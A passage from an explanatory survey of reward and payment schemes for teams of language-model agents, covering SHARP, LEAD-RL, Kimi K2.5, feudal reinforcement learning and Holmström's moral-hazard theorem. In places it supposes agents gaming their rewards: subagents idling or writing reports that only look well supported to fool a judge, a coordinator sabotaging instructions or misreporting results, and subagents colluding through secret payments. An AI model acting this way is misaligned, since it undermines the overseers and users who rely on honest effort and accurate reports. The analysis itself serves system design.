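Difference rewards can also add up to less than the value the team produced. If two subagents find the same fact, removing either one doesn't change the team's result, so both get zero, although the team needed one of them.

### Credit in teams of language models

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies these ideas to a planner that assigns subtasks to workers equipped with tools such as web search. A single model plays every role under different prompts. The training method, SHARP, gives each agent a weighted sum of three rewards: a shared reward for a correct final answer, one for valid tool calls, and one for the agent's own contribution.

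SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value, but it uses the difference reward for workers because exact Shapley values would take too much computation. It masks one worker's part of the record, leaves the others' parts unchanged, and checks whether the final answer is still correct, so a worker's credit is 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit is a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. With three workers at 1, 0 and −1, the planner gets a third of that constant, so a harmful worker can lower the planner's credit but can't make it negative.

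On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, the baseline without contribution credit scored 47.00. Crediting only the planner raised the score to 47.60, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, and crediting both raised it to 50.76. The gain from crediting both was more than twice the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because better subtasks give workers more to contribute. The advantage was smaller in other comparisons. SHARP averaged 32.56 across four benchmarks, against 30.81 for the strongest rival, and led by only 0.19 points on one of them.

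The share of harmful workers fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent, and the share of useful ones rose from 11.03 to 12.96 per cent. More than four-fifths of the workers had a credit of zero. The researchers suspect that much of the tool use in such teams is redundant or neutral. Some of the zeros may also come from the measure itself, which gives no credit to two workers who duplicate each other's success.

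In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use another language model to judge a subagent's report instead of estimating what would have happened without the subagent. They give the judge the question, the correct answer, and the subagent's instructions, report and tool outputs, but not whether the team succeeded. The judge labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and any label it gives with less than 80 per cent confidence becomes neutral.

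The label determines how much of the team's reward reaches the subagent. A subagent whose report is labeled harmful gets no positive signal when the team does better than average, and one whose report is labeled helpful gets no negative signal when the team does worse. If the report is labeled neutral, the subagent receives the team's signal unchanged. The coordinator always receives the full signal, and one shared model learns both roles together.

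Wu and colleagues compared this method, LEAD-RL, with two others on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. All three started from the same model, already trained on examples of delegation. The last column gives the number of tool calls along the slowest chain of work.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps on the slowest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
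| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Coordinator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both, equal team reward | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

The third row confirms the worry about equal rewards. After training, fewer reports were helpful, more were harmful, and the team got fewer answers right. LEAD-RL reversed all three changes and shortened the slowest path by 24.5 per cent compared with the equal reward, although its reward didn't favour speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the path was shorter because reliable reports leave less to check, but they didn't measure this.

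However, accuracy rose only about one point over the starting model. The original model, before it had seen any examples of delegation, scored 58.0 per cent as a team, so the examples raised accuracy far more than the division of credit did. Some improvement in the figures for helpful and harmful reports was also to be expected, because they come from the same rubric that guided the training.

LEAD-RL could also reward subagents that do little work. The rubric classes a cautious but failed search as neutral, so a subagent that barely searched could write a report that looks like one and still share in the team's success. After training, about 59 per cent of reports were neither helpful nor harmful, so most subagents were still learning from an equal team reward.

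### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, avoids the question of which agent deserves credit by training only one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a coordinator that learns to create subagents and assign them work. The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and their weights stay fixed. The paper's reasons for this are that whether an answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent did, and that training all the agents at once is unstable.

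The coordinator's reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards creating subagents, because a coordinator that is still learning tends to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage the coordinator to start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the middle term rewards finished subtasks. The last term measures the quality of the result. The developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the last term remains by the end.

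With subagents, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, against 60.6 when it worked alone. That gap overstates the team's advantage, because a single Kimi K2.5 scored 74.9 once it had a method for managing its limited context, only 3.5 points below the team. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the team scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7. None of these results compares fixed subagents with subagents that learn.

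Wu and colleagues did make that comparison, and in their test training only the coordinator lowered accuracy. They suggest this may be because, if the updated model then plays both roles, the coordinator works with subagents it never trained with. One experiment doesn't settle the matter, and the design is still in use. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the help page for a product that now runs up to 300 subagents, still describes the method as freezing the subagents and training only the coordinator. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) also updates only the coordinator, and rewards it for good results, low cost and complete plans.

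Fixed subagents can't learn to idle or to stop idling. If they do idle, the coordinator can only learn to give them clearer instructions or less to do.

Developers can also train the subagent while keeping the main model fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, a search subagent rewarded for how much it improves a fixed model's answers compared with ordinary document retrieval. This is close to a difference reward in which ordinary retrieval replaces the subagent in the baseline. The fixed model in some of these experiments was Claude, so a developer can train a subagent to work with a coordinator that the developer cannot retrain.

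### The feudal precedent

The idea of a coordinator that directs other learners goes back to *feudal reinforcement learning*, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1993. A manager sets tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for those below them. Under their principle of "reward hiding", as *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes it, a sub-manager earns its reward by completing its task, whether or not the task served the goals of those higher up. A subagent that followed a bad instruction well would earn its full reward, and the coordinator would bear the consequences. SHARP and LEAD-RL instead tie part of the subagent's reward to the final answer.

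Later systems relaxed the rule or moved it into teams of separate agents. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rewards the worker for following the manager's goals but also lets it keep the task reward. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the manager sends each worker a message that determines what the worker is rewarded for. The manager resembles a coordinator that learns which contracts to offer its subagents, except that its own reward, which comes from the environment, doesn't shrink when a worker earns more.

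Jang, Klabjan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multiple Coordinated Agents under Directed Acyclic Graph Constraints*, came closer to setting a budget for rewards. They trained one component to set goals and another to give each agent extra rewards according to its estimated contribution. In their theoretical model, the contributions to a result can't exceed 100 per cent, so the extra rewards never total more than the team earned. They needed this limit to prove that agents pursuing the rewards also raise a guaranteed minimum for the team, not because anyone has to fund the rewards. The method outperformed others in four test environments, including a scheduling problem from an Intel packaging and test factory.

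### Where the developer's control ends

Training can leave a subagent with aims that the developer didn't intend. A subagent that learns from a judge may learn to write reports that only look well supported. LEAD-RL's judge reads at most 8,000 characters of the evidence behind a report and runs no searches of its own. A prompt can also bring back a conflict that training had removed. Malenfant's instruction to pursue a private payoff may have done this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron.

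Many coordinators also use models that their developers rent and can't retrain. Moonshot's method still partly works, since the coordinator can learn which subagents to use and how to instruct them. But the coordinator can't use a difference reward of 40 to train a subagent whose weights belong to someone else. It also lacks the correct answer that SHARP and LEAD-RL use to assign credit, because the user doesn't have that answer either.

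When the subagents have different owners, no single developer sets all the rewards. Radke and colleagues note that purely pro-social agents may be impossible when different manufacturers design them. A supplier can train its subagent to save tokens when the coordinator needs a careful search, and the coordinator can't change that by dividing credit differently in its own training. It has to offer the supplier something, which comes out of the 90.

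## What can transfers achieve when every agent's action can be seen?

Suppose the coordinator can check whether each subagent worked. It promises 10 to any subagent that works and nothing to one that idles. The payment of 10 only offsets the effort, so a subagent ends up with 0 either way, and slightly more than 10 makes working the better choice. Both work, and the coordinator pays out 20 of the 90 and keeps 70, which is the whole surplus. Without payments it would have kept 20.

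Neither subagent earns a rent, and the coordinator bears the full cost of effort and receives its full value, so the coordinator's interest now matches the team's. If one subagent's effort cost 45 instead of 10, the coordinator wouldn't buy it, because it adds only 40, and the team would also be better off with that subagent idle.

The coordinator must know what effort costs. If it offers 8, both subagents idle, and if it offers 25, both work but the coordinator keeps only 40. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* how a principal that sees every action can learn such costs. The principal attaches a payment to each action, and after every round it moves some of the payment from the action the agent chose to the others. The agent shifts toward the actions that have become more rewarding, and over time the average payments approach the point where it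 is indifferent between its actions. For a subagent in the running example, working pays 10 more than idling at that point.

The method works on any *no-regret* learner, an agent whose long-run average earnings per round are at least about what the best single action would have earned it. With several agents, the principal studies one at a time and keeps the others' actions fixed by paying them well to follow instructions. This is slow in a large team because the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to the number of combinations of actions, which is 4 for two subagents that can work or idle and 1,024 for ten. A subagent that understood the payments' purpose might also refuse low offers to make the principal think it requires higher ones.

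### Promises that nobody has to pay

A promise of payment can change what agents do even if nothing is ever paid. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outside party with an interest in how a game is played. The party cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. It can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the agents do, and the agents trust it to pay. Large enough promised payments can bring about any outcome, so Monderer and Tennenholtz ask how much the party ends up paying, an amount they call k.

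In Malenfant's game, an agent gains by querying only if its partner queries too, and k is zero. Suppose a sponsor promises 0.46 to any agent that queries while its partner does not.

| An agent's payoff if it | Partner doesn't query | Partner queries |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't query | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| queries, without the promise | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| queries, with the promise | 0.36 | 0.55 |

With the promise, querying is better whatever the partner does, which makes it a *dominant* action. Both agents therefore query, so neither is owed the 0.46. Malenfant didn't test such a promise.

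The general formula appears in a paper on agents that pay each other. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, write it as

k = Σⱼ (uⱼ\* − uⱼ),

where uⱼ is agent j's payoff in the desired outcome and uⱼ\* is the most it could get while the others keep to that outcome. In Malenfant's game nobody gains by being the only one to stop querying, so k is 0. In the running example each unpaid subagent saves 10 by idling, so k is 20, and no cleverly worded promise can bring that down. Free promises help agents that would gladly cooperate if they were sure of each other. They can't replace payment where an agent would rather idle while its partner works.

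A promise that is expected to cost nothing can still require payments at first, because agents that learn by trial and error will sometimes query alone. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that, for no-regret learners, the average payment per round shrinks toward zero over time.

### When agents make offers to one another

Agents of equal standing could also pay each other. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two agents does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with agent A's payoff first in each cell.

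| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Without payments both defect, and the pair earns 0.4 instead of 1.2.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies players who make binding offers of transfers before the game starts, where each offer can depend on everyone's later actions. The outcome is not always efficient, even though the players know all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write.

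The dilemma above shows how this can happen. An agent can use its offers to get a better deal for itself instead of supporting the best outcome for the pair. Suppose A and B have made offers under which both cooperate:

1. A cancels B's offers by promising to pay back whatever B pays it.
2. A also promises B slightly more than 0.2 if B cooperates while A defects.
3. Defecting is now best for A whatever B does. B gets 0.2 if it defects too and slightly more if it cooperates, so it cooperates.
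4. A receives 1 and pays a little over 0.2, which leaves it with almost 0.8.

B could do the same to A. Offers that sustain mutual cooperation would therefore have to leave each agent with about 0.8, or 1.6 in total, but mutual cooperation yields a total of only 1.2.

Kolumbus and colleagues use the same cancelling move in their proofs, and they work out where no-regret learners end up when their users choose the offers. In symmetric dilemmas like this one, where a lone defector gets more than twice what each agent gets from mutual defection, one agent defects and pays the other to cooperate. The paying agent also promises the other the largest sum the rules allow for any round in which the payer cooperates. It never has to pay this sum, but the promise stops the other agent from bribing it to cooperate, since the other could at most pay the same sum back. With the payoffs above, the pair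 would earn 1.0 in total, with almost 0.8 going to the payer and just over 0.2 to the other agent. That total is much better than 0.4, but 0.2 short of the total from mutual cooperation.

The cancelling argument holds only for two agents. If B promises to pay a third agent, C, A can't cancel that promise by returning the money, because A never receives it. Promises between B and C may keep C to a good plan after A has tried to upset it, so a third agent can make cooperation easier to sustain. But these promises may also hurt A, who has no remedy. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that, for two players with learning agents, an equilibrium with payments (a set of offers that neither player gains by changing alone) never leaves either player worse off than having no payments. They note that this can fail with more players.

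*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds more efficiency of a certain type when two players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

### Paying only those who keep to the plan

In Liu and colleagues' setup, the agents start from a plan that assigns each of them an action, and each may promise payments to the others. Agent A's payment to agent B can depend only on whether B keeps to its own part of the plan. The money can sit in escrow until someone has checked B's action, so B can't take it and then deviate.

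Such a scheme has to meet two conditions. *Stability* requires that the payments an agent would forfeit by deviating be at least as large as what it would gain:

payments promised to agent i ≥ i's payoff from its best deviation − i's payoff under the plan.

The other condition, which the paper calls *compatibility*, limits what an agent is willing to pay. For any group of recipients,

agent i's payments to the group ≤ i's payoff under the plan − i's payoff if the group does its worst.

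If an agent paid more than this, it would do better to keep the money and put up with the consequences.

In the dilemma, an agent gains 0.4 by defecting on a cooperating partner, so each must receive at least 0.4 to cooperate. An agent loses 0.6 if its partner defects, so each will pay up to 0.6 for its partner's cooperation. If both promise 0.4 and cooperate, the payments cancel and each agent still gets 0.6. The promises still deter defection, because an agent that defects alone loses the 0.4 it was due and still owes the 0.4 it promised.

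The same conditions give a range for the coordinator's payments. Each subagent needs at least 10. The coordinator would lose 40 if one of them idled and 70 if both did, so it will pay up to 40 to either subagent but no more than 70 to the two together. Two payments of 40 would exceed the joint limit, even though each is acceptable on its own. The two difference rewards added up to more than the team had gained for the same reason.

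Liu and colleagues prove their strongest results for games in which each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate interactions with each other agent. In these games, it is enough to check payments pair by pair, and suitable payments can support any plan that maximizes the total payoff. The running example isn't such a game, because two solid halves are worth more together than separately, but payments of 10 still meet both conditions.

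In these pairwise games, agents can also learn what to pay without knowing each other's payoffs. After each round, an agent pays each partner the difference between the payoff it received from their interaction and the lowest payoff the partner's choice could have given it. Each agent then adjusts its behavior to raise its own payoff plus the payments it receives. This resembles the difference reward, except that the other agents have to fund it. In simulated games with 64 players and randomly drawn connections, the learning agents reached higher total payoffs with payments than without.

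### Withdrawing a payment and defecting at once

The two conditions can both hold and the scheme can still fail. Liu and colleagues prove this with a variant of the dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| A defects | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Mutual cooperation again gives the highest total. A would gain 0.4 by defecting, so suppose B promises A 0.4 for cooperating and A promises nothing. B has the following choices.

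| What B does | How A responds | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and cooperates | Cooperates | 0.20 |
| Withdraws the payment but cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| Pays but defects | Cooperates | 0.15 |
| Withdraws the payment and defects | Defects | 0.50 |

B loses by changing only its payment or only its action, but gains 0.30 by changing both. Stability and compatibility don't account for this because they are defined as if different agents chose the payment and the action.

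Changing the amounts doesn't help. A needs at least 0.4 from B. But B can always secure 0.5 by withdrawing its payment and defecting, so it will give up at most a net 0.1 of its 0.6, and A would have to pay back at least 0.3. A won't pay more than 0.2, because if B defected, A could still get 0.4 from the game by cooperating, instead of 0.6.

The running example avoids the problem because no agent in it both pays and works. If the coordinator withdraws its payments, the subagents idle and the coordinator keeps only 20. A subagent that idles forfeits its 10. The problem could return if the coordinator also wrote part of the report, because it could then withhold a payment and skimp on its own part at the same time.

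Liu and colleagues propose a mediator for agents that both pay and act. The mediator offers each agent a package of an action to take and a net amount to pay or receive. An agent can accept the whole package or decline it, and if it accepts, both parts are legally enforced. The net payments must add up to zero, and each agent must get at least what it could secure for itself if the others did their worst. In the game above, each agent can secure 0.5 by defecting, so the mediator can propose mutual cooperation without payments, and both agents will accept because they each get 0.6. In any finite game, a mediator can support every plan whose total payoff is at least that of the worst equilibrium without payments.

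This solution assumes a mediator that can hold agents to their actions. Such a mediator doesn't need to pay an agent for choosing an action, so payments only give agents a reason to sign up. A program that runs a team of language models can hold money and release it by rule, but it can't compel a subagent to read its sources carefully. The worst-case payoff may also overstate an agent's loss from declining, because the other agents might have to lower their own payoffs to punish it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this threat need not be credible, though it is in the game above, where each agent does best to defect if the other defects.

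### When users let their learning agents pay

The agents in these models might belong to different users, who have their own reasons to allow payments. Kolumbus and colleagues study a model in which each user sets a payment policy for a learning agent, and the agents then play the same game many times. They ask whether a situation without payments would last, or whether some user would gain by introducing them.

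In many games, some user would gain by paying the others. Learning agents sometimes settle on a poor outcome even though there is a better one that no agent would gain by leaving on its own. Some user then profits from paying the others to move to the better outcome, and the cost per round fades once the agents have learned to stay there.

If agents would want to leave the better outcome, the payer has to keep compensating them. Each of the other agents must end up with at least what it could get by deviating, so the payer gains only if the total payoff rises by more than the others' payoffs must rise. The coordinator meets this condition because a subagent that idles beside a working colleague gets 0, no more than it gets when both idle. The coordinator therefore keeps the whole gain of 50 when it raises the surplus from 20 to 70.

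Payments that benefit the players may harm someone else. Kolumbus and colleagues show this with auctions, where automated agents already do much of the bidding for online ads. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The user who values the item most can have its agent pay the others a tiny amount for bidding zero, and promise them a very large sum if its own agent ever bids anything but the item's true value to the user. Its agent learns to bid the true value, the others learn to bid zero, and the seller's revenue falls to zero in the long run. The item still goes to the user who values it most, so the payments shift money from the seller to the bidders without reducing the total gain.

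Some value is also lost in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. If two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, common learning algorithms would settle on a price of about 0.5, leaving the first bidder a profit of 0.5 and the second nothing. If the first bidder's agent pays the other 0.25 whenever the other bids zero, then by the formulas of Kolumbus and colleagues, the first bidder's average profit rises to about 0.56 and the second's to 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls to about 0.10. The second bidder wins about 18 per cent of the rounds although it values the item less, so the total value falls by almost 9 per cent. This is close to the largest loss such a payment can cause for any pair of values.

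A coordinator that auctioned subtasks to its subagents would be in the seller's position, except that the subagents would bid the fee they want to receive. Like the seller, it would depend on competition that the bidders could agree to avoid, and the payments between the subagents might be secret.

### What has to hold outside the model

All these results assume that someone can verify what each agent did. For a language model, this is realistic for only some actions. A coordinator with access to the logs can confirm that a subagent ran twenty searches, but not that it thought carefully about what it found. If the coordinator pays 10 for twenty searches, a subagent that cares about the fee may run them and ignore the results, and its report may be worth no more than a careless one.

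The promises also have to be enforceable, which is easiest to overlook when the payer expects to pay nothing. The sponsor who promises 0.46 in Malenfant's game must be able to pay it, and the agents must believe this, even though the sponsor never has to pay in a successful round. Holding the money in escrow would solve this problem, but it would tie the money up.

Finally, every payoff in the models is measured in the same unit, so a payment is worth as much to the recipient as to the payer. AI agents with different aims may not value a payment equally. Suppose each payment in the dilemma, perhaps in compute credits, were worth only half as much to the recipient as to the payer. An agent would then have to pay 0.8 to give its partner the 0.4 needed to prevent defection. It is willing to pay only 0.6, so both would defect again.

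Verification is the hardest of these requirements to meet for a coordinator that can pay in money its subagents' owners value. If the coordinator sees only the finished report, it may suspect from a poor result that one subagent idled, but it can't tell which one, so it can't tie a promised payment of 10 to effort.

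## What if only the team's joint result can be seen?

When the coordinator sees only the finished report, it can base a subagent's reward only on the whole report's value. If the subagents divide that value among themselves, each one bears the full burden of its effort but gets only part of the value it adds. Holmström (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no way of dividing the whole value solves this problem when effort can vary by small amounts. Malenfant based the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game on the same problem.

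This section needs a separate example because the subagents in the running example can only work or idle. Two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂, each any number from zero up. Output is x = e₁ + e₂, and an effort of e costs an agent e²/2. The surplus, e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2, is largest when both choose 1. Output is then 2, the total cost is 1, and the surplus is 1.

If each agent gets half the output, an extra unit of output is worth only 1/2 to it, so it stops at an effort of 1/2, where more effort would cost it more than it gains. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.75. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. If one agent gets all the output, it chooses an effort of 1 and the other chooses 0, so the surplus is 0.5.

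Larger teams lose more surplus. With n agents sharing the output equally, each chooses an effort of 1/n, so output stays at 1 however many agents join. Ten agents would produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

### Holmström's theorem

In the general version, n agents choose efforts aᵢ, and output x depends only on these efforts and rises smoothly with each. Agent i's effort costs it vᵢ(aᵢ). A sharing rule pays agent i an amount sᵢ(x), and budget balance requires these amounts to add up to x for every possible x. Holmström proved that if there are at least two agents and the efficient plan needs effort from all of them, no balanced sharing rule makes that plan an equilibrium, because at least one agent always gains by departing from it.

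The short argument compares slopes. At the efficient efforts, the last bit of effort adds as much output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

But agent i stops where the last bit of effort adds as much to its own pay as it costs:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so agent i must receive the full value of any extra output. This must hold for every agent, so the slopes must add up to n. But under budget balance the payments add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1.

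Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, labels this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. A rule could also cut everyone's pay sharply as soon as output misses a target. The full proof covers such rules too:

1. Suppose a balanced rule does support the efficient efforts, which produce x\*. Any one agent could lower output by a small amount ε by cutting its own effort.
2. The coordinator sees x\* − ε whoever is responsible, so the rule has to deter all the agents at once. Each agent's pay must fall by at least the effort cost it would have saved.
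3. Near the efficient point, that saving is about ε for each agent. Total pay must therefore fall by about nε.
4. Under budget balance, total pay falls by exactly ε, which is too little when there are two or more agents.

In the example, an agent that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095. Deterring both agents would take 0.19 in lost pay, but one agent's cut lowers output by only 0.1. Fines don't help if the money stays in the team, because the theorem already allows negative payments.

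### A budget breaker that gains from failure

Holmström concluded that a team needs a budget breaker, someone to run a scheme whose payments don't always add up to the team's output. Suppose the budget breaker collects the output, x, and pays each agent x − 1. Each agent receives the full value of any extra output, so it chooses an effort of 1 whatever the other does. Output is then 2, each agent receives 1, and the payments add up to exactly the output.

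The budget breaker keeps x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x.

| Output | Paid to the two agents | Left for the budget breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

So the budget breaker gains when the team falls short. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this can keep the promised equilibrium from being credible. They use this to explain why active monitoring is more common than budget breaking, even though budget breaking would save the cost of supervision.

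A secret bribe can make the scheme fail. The budget breaker offers one agent 0.6 to idle, and the agent accepts because working would have netted it only 0.5. Output is then 1, so the contract pays neither agent, and the budget breaker keeps 0.4 after the bribe. The other agent has spent 0.5 on effort for no pay, so an agent that foresees this will refuse to join.

The temptation grows with the size of the team. If n agents each receive the full value of an extra unit of output, the budget breaker pays out n for a unit worth 1, so it gains n − 1 from every unit the team fails to produce.

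### When the coordinator breaks the budget

The coordinator is a risky choice of budget breaker. It collects the reward and carries out no subtask, but it also decides what the subtasks are. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave vague instructions by mistake, but a coordinator that kept 2 − x would profit from giving them on purpose, or from allotting its subagents too few tokens.

If the coordinator also judges the result, it can gain without damaging the work. Suppose the agents produce 2 and the coordinator announces 1.5. It pays out 1 and keeps the other 1, whereas sabotaging the work down to 1.5 would have left it only 0.5. A test that both sides can run would stop the false announcement but not the vague instructions, because the test would correctly show a poor result.

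If good planning takes effort, even an honest coordinator is part of the productive team, and the theorem applies to all three agents. If the coordinator's effort adds to output and costs as much as the others' does, three equal shares reduce each agent's effort to 1/3, and the surplus is about 0.83 instead of the possible 1.5. A budget breaker can avoid these problems only if it doesn't plan, carry out or judge the work, and can't secretly pay those who do.

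### Group penalties

Border describes another rule that breaks the budget. Each agent gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, suppose each agent gets 0.9 if output is at least 2. An agent that expects its partner to choose 1 nets 0.4 by also choosing 1 and at most 0 by choosing less. No agent pays a fine, so the rule respects limited liability.

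However, an agent that expects its partner to idle would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn the 0.9, so both agents idling is also an equilibrium. The scheme needs an exact target and accurate measurement too, because if a report worth 2 is scored at 1.99, no one gets the bonus.

The penalty is also hard to enforce. If output is 1.9, the contract requires the agents to give it up, but Rasmusen (1987) observes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that they would all rather repudiate the contract and share the output. If they expect to do so, they lose little from a small shortfall, and the threat doesn't deter them. Handing the forfeited output to an outsider gives someone a reason to insist on the contract, but that outsider then gains from the team's failure, as the budget breaker does. A program that held the money and destroyed it after a shortfall would avoid both problems,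 provided no one could override it.

Rasmusen also found penalties that keep all the output in the team. Under a "scapegoat" contract, a shortfall triggers a lottery that punishes one agent and rewards the others. Under a "massacre" contract, the lottery punishes everyone except one agent, who takes everything. These lotteries can deter risk-averse agents from slacking. The massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does, because no other contract makes slacking so risky. Agents would still want to cancel the lottery once they saw the shortfall, so Rasmusen suggests holding it before they see the output. But an agent trained to maximize its average reward is indifferent to risk, and Holmström's theorem still holds for such agents.

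### When balance and efficiency can coexist

The proof depends on small reductions in effort, so it doesn't cover the running example, where a subagent either works or idles. Suppose for now that the report's values are certain instead of averages, and that the two subagents split its value equally. If both work, each gets 45. If one idles, the report is worth 50 and each gets 25, so the idler saves 10 but loses 20. Both therefore work, and they share the entire value without a budget breaker.

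This works because effort costs are low. Deterring both subagents from idling takes at least 20 in lost pay, and the report loses 40 in value when one of them idles. If effort cost each subagent 22, the team would still do best with both working, but deterring them would take 44 in lost pay. No balanced rule could impose that loss as long as the report is worth 50 whichever subagent idles.

A small difference between the subagents would change this. Suppose the report is worth 49 if subagent A idles and 51 if B does. The value then shows which one idled, and a rule can give everything to the other. *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1992) shows that balance and full efficiency are compatible in almost all partnerships with a finite number of actions and no luck. Exact ties like the two 50s are the exception. In the running example, however, the values are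 only averages, so a result of 49 would be only weak evidence that A idled.

Legros and Matthews find that a team can also be efficient when output depends on the smallest contribution, as in a report that is only as good as its weaker half. Suppose output is the smaller of e₁ and e₂, with the same costs of e²/2. The efficient effort is now 1/2 each, because both agents must work harder to raise output. If each receives half the output, each is willing to choose 1/2 when its partner does. Lower matching efforts are also equilibria, so the agents reach the efficient one only if each expects the other to choose 1/2.

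Even where the theorem applies, they show that a team can come close to efficiency if one member occasionally slacks on purpose. In the example with x = e₁ + e₂, a rule of this kind could work as follows:

- Agent 1 chooses an effort of 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, while agent 2 always chooses 1.
- If output is at least 1, agent 1 receives (x − 1)²/2 and agent 2 gets the rest. This payment exactly covers agent 1's effort, so agent 1 is willing to vary it.
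- If output is below 1, agent 2 pays agent 1 a fine of 25, and agent 1 also keeps the output.

Output falls below 1 only if agent 2 slacks when agent 1 happens to idle. Agent 2 can gain at most about 0.25 by slacking, but it runs a 1 per cent risk of losing 26 (the fine of 25 plus the 1 it would have received), an average loss of 0.26. The average surplus is 0.995. The agents never pay the fine, but agent 2 must be able to pay it though it normally receives only 1, and limited liability rules this out.

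### Measuring more than the total

A coordinator may be able to score a report in several ways, for instance on accuracy, coverage and the quality of its citations. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition under which such scores are enough. If agent i chooses dᵢ separate kinds of effort, and there are n agents and m measures of output, then a scheme that is balanced, efficient and consistent with limited liability exists in almost all cases if and only if

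(d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n − 1) < m.

Two subagents with one kind of effort each would need three measures, and three such subagents would need two. If each of the three decided separately how widely to search and how carefully to check, they would need four measures. The left side is always above 1, so a single measure is never enough, which is consistent with Holmström's theorem.

Comparing subagents can also provide information, and Holmström showed that competition helps only as a way to extract it. If two subagents search the same unreliable database and both return little, the database is probably the cause, and comparing them keeps the coordinator from punishing them for bad luck. If their subtasks have nothing in common, the comparison only makes one subagent's reward depend on the other's luck.

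Imprecise information about individuals can still be useful. Rasmusen considers a team whose output involves no luck, but the payer sees each agent's effort only with error. The payer punishes an agent when output is low and uses the imprecise signals to choose which one. The payer will often pick the wrong agent, but nobody gets punished as long as everyone works.

Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, study a firm that can measure both individual and team performance, and whose workers' efforts reinforce each other. Using both measures would minimise rents, but a team bonus makes each worker's effort depend on what they expect their colleagues to do. In the running example, a subagent that receives 30 per cent of the report's value gains 12 from working if its colleague also works, but only 9 if its colleague is idle. Since effort costs 10, the subagent works only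 if it expects its colleague to. Camboni and Porcellacchia find that the firm typically pays some workers only for their individual performance, even though this means ignoring useful information.

### Monitoring

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a more direct solution in 1972, ten years before Holmström's theorem. A manager monitors each team member, pays them according to what they do, and keeps whatever is left. Unlike the budget breaker who keeps 2 − x, this manager gains when the team produces more, and it has a reason to monitor well because it bears the loss if someone idles unnoticed.

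Monitoring less often saves resources but requires higher fees to motivate effort. Suppose the coordinator in the running example checks each subagent half the time and withholds the fee only from a subagent it catches idling. A fee of 10 is no longer enough, because an idle subagent would still collect it half the time. The fee has to be 20, which leaves a subagent with 10 on average whether it works or idles. The coordinator then keeps an average of 50 minus the cost of one check, compared with 70 minus the cost of two checks if it always checked. Checking half as often is therefore better for the coordinator only if a check costs more than 20.

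In a team of language models, checking whether a subagent overlooked an important source may mean repeating its search, which could take as much work as the subtask itself.

### When the coordinator doesn't know what its subagents can do

The remedies so far assume that the coordinator knows which actions its subagents can take, but a subagent may find a shortcut that nobody anticipated. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) studies a payer who knows only some of the team's possible actions, while the agents know all of them. The payer judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the worst result consistent with what the payer knows. An airline that writes one pay scheme for many changing cabin crews is in a similar position.

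They illustrate the danger with a tournament in which the agent with the higher output wins a bonus b, and a tie splits it. Suppose each agent also has a free action that the payer doesn't know about, such as stealing the other's work. An agent that steals beats one that works honestly, but if both steal, they produce nothing. Both will steal, because stealing is never worse for an agent and often better, so they split b and the payer gets nothing for it. Two subagents competing for a fee might likewise withhold findings from each other or claim each other's results.

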